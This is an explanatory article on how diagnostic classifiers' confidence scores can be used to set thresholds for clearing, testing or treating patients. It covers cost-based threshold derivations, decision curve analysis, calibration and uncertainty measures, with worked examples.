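# Confidence thresholds for sending patients to further tests in AI-assisted diagnosis

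## What does it mean to defer a patient on a confidence score?

A diagnostic classifier is a program that takes patient data, such as a chest X-ray or a blood measurement, and outputs a label (disease or no disease) and a number called the confidence score. The score usually runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that the patient has the disease. It can differ considerably from the true probability (how closely the two agree is called calibration), but a higher score normally means a higher chance of disease, which is enough for the score to be used in a decision rule.

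Deferring a patient on a confidence score means withholding the classifier's automatic decision and sending the patient to a further test or a human reader. In *How to reduce diagnostic error*, Fanshawe and Vazquez-Montes describe a "neutral zone" for patients whose predicted probability of disease is neither high enough nor low enough for a firm answer, and who may need more tests. They find the idea appealing, partly because doctors often reach a diagnosis in steps. They also warn that if many patients fall in the zone, the extra tests may be expensive, and that this cost must be weighed against the gain in accuracy.

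### One threshold and its error rates

*Explore AI Diagnostic Performance*, a Stanford teaching page by Ravi, Youssef and colleagues, describes an imaginary classifier that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia. The classifier never defers a patient. It flags everyone who scores above a threshold, or cutoff, of 50% as having pneumonia, and flags nobody below it. Of 100 patients, 30 have pneumonia. The classifier flags 25 of them and misses 5, and it also flags 10 of the 70 healthy patients.

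Sensitivity and specificity describe how the classifier does on patients whose true state is known. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients it flags (25 of 30, or 83%), and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag (60 of 70, or 86%). A doctor interpreting a result needs different measures. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease (25 of 35, or 71%), and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who don't (60 of 65, or 92%). The false omission rate is the share of unflagged patients who do have the disease, here pneumonia (5 of 65, or 8%). If the hospital gives the unflagged patients no further test or reading because of the AI's result, it has cleared them, and the 5 with pneumonia are false negatives.

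Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence, the share of people in the group who have the disease. In another of the page's scenarios, cutting prevalence from 30% to 10% at the same threshold lowers the positive predictive value from about 50% to about 25%. Prevalence is far lower still in screening programmes. If 100 of 10,000 people are ill, a classifier with the sensitivity and specificity of the first example flags about 83 ill people and about 1,410 healthy ones, so fewer than 6% of those flagged are ill. The false omission rate drops to about 0.2%, but the classifier still misses 17 of every 100 ill people. A low false omission rate means little unless it is compared with the prevalence, because clearing all 10,000 people here without examining anyone would give a rate of only 1%.

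Lowering the single threshold makes the classifier detect more of the patients who are ill but also flag more who are healthy, and raising it does the reverse. Wherever the threshold is set, a patient scoring just below it is sent home and one scoring just above it is treated, even though their scores are nearly the same.

### Two thresholds, with an invented example

Deferral requires two thresholds. The hospital clears patients who score below the lower threshold, sends those between the thresholds (the deferral band) for a further test, and treats those above the upper threshold as positive without one. Coverage is the share of patients who are not deferred. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls these three regions the rule-out zone, gray zone and rule-in zone.

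Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 patients, 100 of them diseased, and two thresholds split them like this:

| Band | Patients | Diseased | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 4 | 0.05% |
| Middle | 1,940 | 39 | 2.0% |
| High | 60 | 57 | 95% |

Suppose also that the follow-up test finds every case and never raises a false alarm. If the hospital acts only on the high band and clears everyone else, it does no further tests and misses 43 cases. If it tests the middle band too, it does 1,940 tests, finds 39 more cases and misses 4. That is about 50 tests per case found, at a coverage of 80.6%. Testing the low band as well would find the last 4 cases with 8,000 more tests, or 2,000 per case.

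The choice of threshold should depend on the yield among the patients that a small shift would add, rather than on the average yield. Testing both bands takes 9,940 tests to find 43 cases, or about 231 tests per case, but this average obscures the fact that the second batch of tests found one-fortieth as many cases per test as the first. How many tests are worth doing to find one case depends on the consequences of a missed case and of a test, which the example doesn't specify.

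Real data show the same slope. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) used 114,229 past screening mammograms from a single site. Of these, 864 (0.76%) came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within a year. They scored the images with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates one-year cancer risk, and worked out what would have happened if radiologists had read only the mammograms above a given score. Radiologists had read all of the mammograms, so the data also show which cancers they caught.

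The radiologists caught 575 cancers among the 29,009 mammograms that scored above 0.20, or one for every 50 readings. They caught 111 among the 44,093 that scored between 0.05 and 0.20, about one for every 400 readings, and 30 among the 41,127 that scored lowest, roughly one for every 1,370. Clearing every mammogram that scored up to 0.20 would have cut the radiologists' caseload by 75%, with a false omission rate of 0.26%. It would have cleared 223 of the 864 women with cancer, though the radiologists had missed 82 of those 223 as well.

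### A minimum confidence and a pair of thresholds

Much of the machine-learning literature on deferral uses a rule that looks like the one above and behaves differently. It asks for a minimum confidence in whichever label the classifier predicts. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, write out both versions. If p is the estimated probability of disease, the minimum-confidence rule accepts the classifier's label when

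max(p, 1 − p) > θ

and defers otherwise. The two-threshold rule defers when p lies between a lower bound and an upper bound, and it sets the bounds separately.

If θ = 0.9, the first rule acts on patients whose predicted probability of disease is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and defers the rest. It therefore has two thresholds, which must be equally far from the two ends of the scale. A patient at 0.30 is a doubtful negative and a patient at 0.70 is a doubtful positive, but both have a confidence of 0.70, so the rule defers both or neither. Yet a mistake about the first patient leaves a disease untreated, while a mistake about the second causes unnecessary treatment or worry.

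The minimum-confidence rule works badly when the disease is rare. In the invented example, taking the scores at face value, the average patient in the middle band has a 2% chance of disease, so the negative label has 98% confidence. At θ = 0.9 the rule clears that patient, whose risk is twice that of the whole group and forty times that of the low band. To send the average middle-band patient to a test, the hospital would have to raise θ above 0.98, and would then also test the average patient in the high band, who is 95% likely to be ill.

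Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, trace the minimum-confidence version to Chow's rule, which dates from 1970 and in its basic form treats all types of error alike. They show that this can work badly for a rare class. In one of their datasets, of shellfish measurements, 8% of cases are positive. A method that weighted both types of error equally, with a 30% cap on the share of cases withheld, withheld 73% of the positives and 27% of the negatives, and it found only 26% of the remaining positives. Their own method caps each class separately. With both caps at 30%, it withheld 28% of the positives and found 83% of the remaining positives.

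Pugnana and Ruggieri ran a cleaner comparison, keeping the type of classifier fixed and changing only the rule for withholding. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. On a credit dataset with 6.7% positives, they raised the target share of cases to withhold from 1% to 25%. Under the minimum-confidence rule, the AUC among the remaining cases fell from 0.86 to 0.74. Under a rule with two thresholds that took account of the true labels, it rose from 0.87 to 0.90. The comparison favoured the second rule, which Pugnana and Ruggieri had designed to raise AUC, and that rule did worse on plain accuracy. But plain accuracy treats a missed positive and a false alarm as equally bad, which is also the problem with the minimum-confidence rule.

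The simpler rule can still be useful, and medical researchers do use it. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) use the larger of the two class probabilities as the confidence score. They keep the most confident predictions, refer the rest to a cytopathologist (a doctor who examines cells), and measure the error rate among the predictions they keep. About three-quarters of their 917 cell images are abnormal, but they point out that a screening population is mostly normal. In such a population, the confident predictions would nearly always be "normal", so a good result on their images is little guide to how many abnormal smears the same rule would clear.

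The two rules can also give nearly the same thresholds. *Clinical validation of a plasma-based antibody-free LC–MS method* reports on a blood test for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, in people with mild cognitive impairment. The researchers wanted both predictive values to reach 87.5% in a group where 62% had amyloid. This gave thresholds of 0.30 and 0.67, close to those from a minimum confidence of about 0.7. When the condition is common and both predictive values have the same target, a symmetrical rule is a reasonable approximation.

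Another reason to set the two ends separately is that a classifier can be good at one and poor at the other. Kim and colleagues compared two commercial mammography systems on 1,000 cases. The first had the higher AUC, 0.928 against 0.882. But when they set each system's lower threshold so that no cancer fell below it, the first could clear 167 women and the second 290. (They set the thresholds on the same 1,000 cases, so the absence of missed cancers holds by construction.) Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that several thresholds help when mistakes on one class are more serious, but take more data and computation to set than a single one.

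### Where the deferred patient goes

Deferring a patient means only that the classifier's answer is not used on its own. *From microscopy to antimicrobial decisions*, a 2026 roadmap for treating infections in intensive care, recommends that an intermediate result trigger review by the team that oversees antibiotic use, additional sampling, or repeat testing. These steps differ in how much information they can add to what the classifier already had.

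A different test brings in new information. In the amyloid study, 27.1% of patients fell between the thresholds and would have needed a lumbar puncture or a brain scan. Ordering a different test is the right response when the existing data cannot separate the ill from the healthy. Hendrickx and colleagues call this situation ambiguity, and stress that more training data will not resolve it if the measurements leave out something essential. Ordering a different test also carries the heaviest test burden, meaning the number of further tests and their cost, delay and harm. The amyloid test had a sensitivity of 94.4%, but only after the researchers had excluded the patients between the thresholds. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, warn that leaving out intermediate results can make a test look more accurate than it is, because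 the remaining patients are the clear-cut ones.

A human reader usually looks at the same image the classifier had, perhaps with the patient's history and earlier scans. In the mammography data of Bernstein and colleagues, the radiologists had caught 575 (90%) of the 641 cancers that scored above 0.20. If a reader of that quality replaced the perfect test in the invented example, the reader would find 35 of the 39 cases in the middle band, and the hospital would miss 8 patients in all instead of 4. If the reader also raised a false alarm on 5% of the healthy patients in that band, about 95 healthy patients would go on to further investigation. Kim and colleagues found that the cases in their gray zone were hard for radiologists as well as for the software, so a reader's average accuracy may overstate their accuracy on deferred patients.

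Repeating the same test is often the cheapest choice, but whether it helps depends on why the first result was unclear. Stahlmann and colleagues distinguish uninterpretable results, such as those from a poor image, from intermediate ones, which are valid measurements that fall between clearly positive and clearly negative. Clinicians can usually just redo a test that gave an uninterpretable result, provided that the failure had nothing to do with the disease. Repetition also helps when a laboratory process varies by chance. *High diagnostic performance of independent alpha-synuclein seed amplification assays* describes a test for Parkinson's disease that runs each sample of spinal fluid several times. One laboratory ran four repeats and counted the sample as positive if at least two were positive. Whenever only one was positive, it ran another four, and all of those were negative every time.

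Repeating a test on a patient who is truly borderline will tend to give another intermediate result. Many image classifiers also return exactly the same score for the same file, so a useful repeat requires a new image.

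## How do the costs of a missed case and of a test fix the threshold?

Chow developed the first cost-based rule for deferral for machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow gave each possible outcome a cost and looked for the rule with the lowest expected cost. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections, which are cases where the machine gives no answer. A rejection corresponds to deferring a patient.

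Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs d. If the most probable label has probability m, giving that label has an expected cost of 1 − m, the chance that it is wrong. Rejecting always costs d. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when 1 − m is greater than d, which is the same as

m < 1 − d

Under Chow's rule, a hospital that sets the minimum confidence θ to 0.9 is acting as if a deferral cost a tenth as much as an error. With two labels and a deferral that costs d = 0.2 times as much as an error, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 then lead to the same decision, so an estimate only has to fall on the correct side of each threshold.

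If the deferral cost d is 0.5 or more, the rule never defers, because the likelier of two labels is wrong at most half the time. If deferral costs nothing, a rule can minimise errors by never classifying anyone, as Patrone and Kearsley (2020) point out in *Classification Under Uncertainty*, a study of COVID-19 antibody tests. A rule that counts only the errors among the patients it classifies has this flaw, because it gives deferral no cost.

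Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are right. Guan and colleagues note that nobody has exact probabilities in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are off. Any threshold derived from costs depends on the same assumption.

### Deriving the two thresholds

For medical use, Chow's rule in this form has two further limitations. It treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and it ignores how good the next test is. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) addresses both. It considers a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat at once. Its "testing" and "test-treatment" thresholds are the lower and upper thresholds of a deferral band.

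Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, sets out the algebra, which is short. Let p be the patient's probability of disease, T the cost of the test, s its sensitivity and c its specificity. F is the cost of a missed case, meaning how much worse off an ill patient is without treatment than with it. A is the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. The unit can be anything, as long as F, A and T share it. The three options have these expected costs:

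- Clear the patient: pF
- Treat the patient: (1 − p)A
- Test, then act on the result: T + p(1 − s)F + (1 − p)(1 − c)A

The third line has three parts because testing each patient costs T, the test misses a share 1 − s of ill patients, and it gives a false alarm for a share 1 − c of healthy patients.

At the lower threshold, clearing and testing cost the same:

pF = T + p(1 − s)F + (1 − p)(1 − c)A

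Subtracting p(1 − s)F from both sides leaves

psF = T + (1 − p)(1 − c)A

and collecting the terms in p gives

p[sF + (1 − c)A] = T + (1 − c)A

Lower threshold = [T + (1 − c)A] / [sF + (1 − c)A]

At the upper threshold, treating and testing cost the same:

(1 − p)A = T + p(1 − s)F + (1 − p)(1 − c)A

Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − c)A from both sides leaves

(1 − p)cA = T + p(1 − s)F

and collecting the terms in p gives

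cA − T = p[cA + (1 − s)F]

Upper threshold = [cA − T] / [cA + (1 − s)F]

For a perfect test, s and c are both 1, and the thresholds simplify to T/F and 1 − T/A. If both mistakes are also equally bad, setting F and A to 1 and T to d gives thresholds of d and 1 − d. The two-label version of Chow's rule is this special case.

Suppose that a missed case costs 100, a false alarm 10 and a test 1. With a perfect test, the lower threshold is 1/100, or 1%, and the upper threshold is 9/10, or 90%. In the invented example of 10,000 patients, the three score bands had disease rates of 0.05%, 2.0% and 95%, so the hospital should clear the low band, test the middle band and treat the high band. The total costs for each band agree:

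| Band | Clear everyone | Test everyone | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 8,000 | 79,960 |
| Middle | 3,900 | 1,940 | 19,010 |
| High | 5,700 | 60 | 30 |

Taking the cheapest option in each row costs 2,370 in all, against 10,000 for testing everybody. (These are band averages. If the score can pick out patients in the middle band whose risk is below 1%, the hospital should clear them too.)

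Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, does the same calculation for a real decision, with short-term deaths as the unit. The patient may have a blood clot in a deep leg vein, and an ultrasound scan was inconclusive. Habbema puts the risk of death from an untreated clot at 10% and from a treated one at 2%, so F is 8 percentage points. Blood thinners kill 1% of patients who have no clot, so A is 1 point. Venography, an X-ray of the veins after an injection of dye, shows almost for certain whether there is a clot but kills 0.2% of patients. The lower threshold is 0.2/8, or 2.5%, and the upper is 1 − 0.2/1, or 80%. Outside that range, venography isn't worth its risk, even though it is nearly always right.

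### Why a weaker test narrows the band

If the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the costs stay the same, the lower threshold becomes 1.5/90.5, or about 1.7%, and the upper threshold becomes 8.5/19.5, or about 44%.

The upper threshold moves so far because a false negative has a high cost and is most likely in patients who are probably ill. For a patient with a 60% chance of disease, treating at once costs 4 on average, because there is a 40% chance that the treatment is unnecessary. Testing first costs 7.2 on average: 1 for the test, 6 for the chance that it misses the disease, and 0.2 for the chance of a false alarm. Treating this patient at once is therefore better. The lower threshold rises somewhat because the weaker test finds fewer of the ill and sends some healthy people for treatment. The middle band in the example still qualifies for testing, but only just,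 since testing it now costs about 3,280 and clearing it costs 3,900.

de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain the narrowing in terms of what a result can change. With no test available, the doctor should treat when p is above A/(A + F), which is about 9% here. A test is useful only if a positive result can lift the patient's probability above that point, or a negative result can push it below. A weak test moves the probability only a little, so it can change the decision only for patients who start close to 9%. This limits the band even when the test is free. With T = 0, the weaker test above is worth doing only between about 0.6% and 49%.

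As T rises or the test gets worse, the two thresholds close in on 9% from either side and eventually meet. Setting the formulas equal shows that the band vanishes when

T ≥ [AF / (A + F)] × (s + c − 1)

With F = 100 and A = 10, no patient should have a perfect test if it costs more than about 9.1. For the weaker test, the limit is about 7.7. If s + c = 1, a positive result is as common among the healthy as among the ill, so the test is useless whatever it costs. In Habbema's example, no probability of disease would justify venography if it killed about 0.9% of patients instead of 0.2%.

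### The exchange rate behind a threshold

A hospital's threshold also implies how bad it takes a missed case to be, relative to a test. With a perfect test, the lower threshold is T/F, so a hospital that clears everyone below 1% is acting as if a missed case were as bad as 100 tests. At a threshold of 0.1%, that rises to 1,000 tests.

Doctors often decide how many tests a missed case is worth without noticing. UCSF's *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a draft textbook chapter, discusses the advice that a baby with a fever should always have a urine culture, even after a negative urine dipstick or microscope test, because that first test misses 20% of infections. Among 1,000 two-month-old boys with a 40% risk of infection, 590 have a negative first test and 80 of those are infected, so finding each infection takes about 7 cultures. Among 1,000 boys with a 2% risk, 837 have a negative first test and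 only 4 of those are infected, so finding each infection takes about 210 cultures. A rule to "always culture" therefore implies that avoiding one missed infection is worth at least 210 cultures. That may be right, but the 20% miss rate is not evidence for it.

Vickers and Elkin built this exchange rate into a measure called net benefit, which they introduced in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula in terms of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. In terms of counts, it is

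net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

where N is the number of patients, TP is the number of ill patients selected for the next step, FP is the number of healthy patients selected, and t is the threshold probability for taking that step. The last factor is the odds at the threshold. At t = 1% it is 1/99, so 99 unnecessary tests cancel out one case found. (The number is 99 and not 100 because the ill patient also has a test, and the gain from finding the case is F − T, or 99.)

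Here is the net benefit per 10,000 patients in the invented example, when "selected" means not cleared:

| Threshold probability | Select everyone | Select middle and high bands | Select high band only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.1 | 94.1 | 57.0 |
| 1% | 0.0 | 76.8 | 57.0 |
| 5% | −421.1 | −4.2 | 56.8 |

Selecting nobody always scores zero. At a 1% threshold, selecting the top two bands is worth as much as finding about 77 cases with no unnecessary tests. At 5%, where only 19 unnecessary tests cancel out the benefit of finding one case, the middle band isn't worth testing. A decision curve plots these scores over a range of thresholds.

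Net benefit can show which of two models to use when the usual measures can't. *Decision curve analysis* cites two models that predict prostate cancer on biopsy. One had the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, and a urologist can't tell from this which model to use. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, also distinguish accuracy from usefulness. Their example of an accuracy measure is Youden's index (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which doesn't include the costs of a missed case or of a test.

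The method still depends on a sensible range of thresholds. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* reports net benefit at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, on the grounds that these are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% and below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable. But the usual bleeding rate doesn't affect what an intervention is worth. The study suggests closer surveillance as one intervention, and if that is cheap, a threshold of 2% could be sensible.

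### Disputed costs

One objection is that nobody knows F and A. Researchers have tried several times to work out the probability above which a doctor should treat tuberculosis without further testing, so it is a good test of how serious this objection is. According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculations based on the harms of the disease and of the drugs give a threshold of about 2% to 3% for tuberculosis that a microscope cannot confirm. Most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. A threshold of 2.5% implies that an untreated case is 39 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, while a threshold of 50% implies that they are equally bad.

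In a study of 242 health professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the threshold they named was 25%, but their own estimates of the harms implied one of 2% to 3%, so the disagreement is mostly not about the facts. They may have combined the numbers badly, or the calculation may leave out something they care about, such as regret at harming a healthy person. In a study of 28 professionals in Rwanda, adding regret and money to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% they named. The same addition made little difference in the larger study. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, build regret into the thresholds because people routinely depart from expected-cost reasoning. Their model may well predict what doctors do better than Pauker and Kassirer's, but that doesn't mean the resulting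 thresholds are better for patients.

The consequences of a missed case and of a test also differ between patients, so a single pair of thresholds for a whole hospital would be wrong for some of them. De Rooij and colleagues report thresholds for hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, which researchers derived from doctors' choices in hypothetical cases and the accuracy of a rapid molecular test. For a stable patient, the test was worthwhile when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the range was 0.08% to 23%. If a classifier gave both patients a 5% chance of tuberculosis, only the unstable patient should have the test. If it gave both a 50% chance, the stable patient should have the test and the unstable patient should start treatment immediately.

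One reply to these objections is that rough costs are often good enough. Habbema suggests varying the assumptions to see whether the decision changes. If the benefit of treating a clot is between 5 and 15 times the harm of treating a patient without one, the threshold for treating without a further test lies between about 6% and 17%, and the dispute doesn't affect patients whose probability of a clot is outside that range. In the invented example with a perfect test, the choice between clearing and testing stays the same in the low and middle bands for any F between about 50 and 2,000 times T, so people who disagree by a factor of 40 about the cost of a missed case could still agree on which of those bands to test.

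Another reply is that a hospital can use different costs for different patients. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, add a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. In the running example, a patient who minds an unnecessary treatment twice as much has A = 20, which raises the upper threshold for a perfect test from 90% to 95% and leaves the lower one at 1%. A patient who minds the test twice as much has thresholds of 2% and 80%. Such weights are hard to obtain reliably. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* finds no consensus on how to determine a treatment threshold, and *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tries having clinicians weigh the harms intuitively.

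The threshold also depends on what the score predicts. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of double counting when the "disease" is itself the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, because the probability of the event and the cost of a missed case then partly measure the same thing. In such cases, they assume that the patient has the underlying condition and consider treatment worthwhile when the risk of the event exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. If treatment does harm equivalent to a 1% risk of the event and prevents 80% of events, it is worthwhile above a risk of 1.25%. A hospital that uses a classifier to predict future events should use this threshold rather than the ones for diagnosis.

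Every threshold, including a software company's default, implies an exchange rate between missed cases and tests, even if nobody has stated their costs. The hospital can only argue about that rate if someone has worked it out.

### Harms that don't share a unit

T has to cover everything bad about a test, which can include very different harms. A CT scan slightly raises the risk of cancer decades later. Tsalatsanis and colleagues list pain, bleeding, infection, sepsis and fainting among the possible effects of a prostate biopsy. A healthy patient called back after screening may be anxious for weeks. Habbema avoids the problem by counting only short-term deaths, but that leaves out non-fatal bleeding and any lasting damage to the leg.

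The usual common unit is the quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by the person's health. Sepsis and a missed cancer can then be compared on one scale, but the weights come from people's judgements, and the anxiety a false alarm causes is easy to leave out. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* argues that the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are impossible to measure in most applications.

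Net benefit needs only the ratio between the cost of a missed case and the cost of a test, and people can estimate that ratio without first choosing a unit. A panel of doctors and patients can discuss how many biopsies they would accept to find one cancer. Their answer still depends on how they weigh pain against survival, and a different panel might well give a different number. This is a good reason to report results over a range of thresholds, but it doesn't justify using a threshold that nobody has compared with any costs.

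### When tests are scarce

The derivation treats the cost of a test, T, as fixed, but it depends on how many other people are waiting for the test. An extra scan adds little cost when the scanner is idle, but it also delays or displaces somebody else's scan when the scanner is fully booked. De Rooij and colleagues accept that where tests are scarce, a patient just above the lower threshold may be better off waiting.

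Chow had already considered a version of this problem in 1957, minimising errors for a given rate of rejection. Hengartner, Cuellar and colleagues (2018), in *CAT*, prove that when all errors count equally and deferrals are limited, the best rule is still a minimum confidence, but the limit, rather than a stated cost, sets its level. They applied the rule to 22,571 pathology reports that a cancer registry needed to sort by tumour site. The classifier got about 25% of them wrong. On the half it was most confident about, it was right 95% of the time, about as good as manual sorting. But they estimate that a national registry with its present staff could pass at most 30% of reports to people, so this classifier could not have met both the limit and the 95% target.

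With unequal costs, a shortage of tests has the same effect as a higher test cost, T. The hospital can add a surcharge to T and raise it until the number of patients in the band matches the number of tests available. If the surcharge takes T from 1 to 3, the perfect-test thresholds move from 1% and 90% to 3% and 70%, and the average patient in the middle band, at 2.0%, no longer gets a test. One extra test would then save about 2 units, the size of the surcharge. Two patients with the same score may get different care on a busy day and a quiet one, which a hospital could reasonably refuse to accept. It could instead set the surcharge for a typical week and let the queue vary.

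Waiting is also worse for patients who are ill, which changes the upper threshold much more than the lower one. Suppose that a delay costs an ill patient 10, a tenth as much as a missed case, and costs a healthy patient nothing. The perfect test then has an expected cost of 1 + 10p. The lower threshold rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, but the upper threshold falls from 90% to 45%. A long queue is therefore mainly a reason to treat likely-ill patients without waiting for the test, and only a weak reason to clear more low-risk patients.

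## Which confidence score picks out the cases that will be wrong?

A threshold of 1% makes sense only if patients who score 1% have about a 1% chance of disease. A classifier is well calibrated when this holds across the whole range of scores, so that, for example, about 10% of patients who score near 10% have the disease. Researchers usually check this by grouping patients with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share who have the disease. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

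Neural networks, the programs behind most image classifiers, tend to give scores too close to 0 or 1. Developers often correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds of disease by a constant, T, chosen using patients left out of the training data. Suppose T is 1.5 and the hospital's thresholds are 1% and 90%, as in the running example with a perfect test. Recalibration then turns an old score of 0.1% into 1%, and an old score of 96.4% into 90%. The hospital now tests patients with old scores between 0.1% and 1%, whom it used to clear, and those with old scores between 90% and 96.4%, whom it used to treat without further tests. In screening, where most people have very low scores, the first group could add many tests.

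A well-calibrated score may still fail to separate patients who have a disease from those who don't. If 1% of a population has the disease, a program that gives everybody a score of 1% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to test. When there are only two labels, temperature scaling leaves patients in the same order, so a hospital that always defers the least certain 10% would defer the same people before and after recalibration. Calibrated scores are therefore necessary for a threshold derived from costs, but a fixed quota of tests needs only a good ranking.

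### Top probability and entropy

The simplest confidence score is the probability of the likelier label, which the minimum-confidence rule uses. Another common choice is entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. For two labels, in bits, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With two labels, entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.88 at p = 0.7 and 0.47 at p = 0.9. It is also 0.88 at p = 0.3, because it doesn't depend on which label is more likely. Entropy falls as the top probability rises, so the two scores rank patients identically. The rankings can differ when there are three or more labels. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same top probability as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but their entropy is 1 bit rather than 1.5.

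Both scores treat a patient with a predicted probability of 50% as the most doubtful, which is wrong if the hospital's decision threshold is 1%. The most doubtful patient is then one at exactly 1%, whose entropy is only 0.08 bits. In *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*, Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) instead use the distance between the predicted probability and the decision threshold. They show that this is equivalent to entropy when the threshold is 50%.

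### Disagreement between models

A single network's output gives no indication of how much it depends on accidents of training. An ensemble addresses this by training several networks and comparing their outputs. There are cheaper versions that reuse one network: Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of it on each run, and test-time augmentation alters the image slightly, for instance by flipping or cropping it. The spread of the outputs then serves as an uncertainty score. (A cruder measure is how many of the models agree on a label.)

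Here are three invented patients, each scored by four networks, with entropies in bits:

| Patient | Outputs of the four networks | Entropy of the average output | Average of the four entropies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The average output is 0.5 for both A and B, so the top probability and the entropy of the average can't distinguish them, but the last two columns can. Researchers call the average of the entropies aleatoric uncertainty, which is doubt that comes from the patient's data. They call the difference between the entropy of the average and the average of the entropies epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt that comes from what the model hasn't learned. Konuk, Welch and colleagues use this split in *A framework for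 assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (2024), but note that it rests on strong assumptions.

The two kinds of doubt call for different next steps. Every network gives patient A even odds, which suggests that the image doesn't contain the answer. A second reader would see the same image, so a different test is the better choice. For patient B, each network gives a confident answer, but the answers conflict. The image may well be readable, but the training data didn't establish how to read it. A radiologist who has seen many similar cases could resolve the disagreement without another test.

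Patient C has a low score on every measure of uncertainty, so none of these measures would lead to further tests, even if C is ill. The networks may agree because the case is easy, or because they were all trained on the same images and those images included too few cases like C's. They can therefore all be wrong even when the difference between them is zero.

Spread is a poor score on its own because it can miss uncertainty, as it does for Patient A, whose outputs don't vary at all even though the disease is as likely to be present as absent. Tan and colleagues tested how much this matters when detecting diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes) in photographs of the retina. They simulated doctors re-examining the 5% of negative results with the highest uncertainty. Ranking patients by how close the ensemble's average was to the decision threshold reduced missed cases by 29%, to 1,918,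 while ranking by spread reduced them by 26%, to 1,997. Dropout did worst of the methods they tried. It gave middling outputs for many healthy eyes, and Tan and colleagues suspect that much of the variation came from the random switching rather than from the photographs.

More elaborate scores sometimes work much better than the top probability, but a hospital whose software reports only the top probability may not lose much. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared methods for retinal screening. Among the most confident 90% of predictions, the error rate for glaucoma was 14.5% with the top probability and 10.8% with test-time augmentation, though the gain depended on the model and the method. Konuk and colleagues compared seven ways of training or running a network on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours and found that none was clearly best. The ordinary network did about as well as the others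 on images from hospitals in the training data, and ensembles did slightly better on images from other hospitals.

### Unfamiliar images

Another approach measures how much a patient's image differs from the training images. The program turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and calculates the distance from the new image's features to those of the training images. A large distance can be a sign that the scan shows the wrong body part or came from an unfamiliar machine.

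Distance from the training images is much weaker than entropy at finding ordinary mistakes. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a test on 10,000 images, of which the classifier got 708 wrong. The 5,000 images ranked most trustworthy included 8 errors when ranked by entropy, 48 when ranked by distance, and 34 when ranked by a combination of three signals. Adding information to the score therefore made the top of the ranking worse. This matters because the patients a hospital clears come from the top of the ranking. An image of an early tumour can have a small distance because it looks like thousands of healthy images in the training set.

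Evidential learning tries to measure ignorance with a single run of a single network. Mahin and Li (2026), in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, train a network to output an amount of evidence for each label instead of a probability. With evidence a for "biopsy" and b for "no biopsy", the uncertainty and the probability of needing a biopsy are

u = 2 / (a + b + 2)

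p = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

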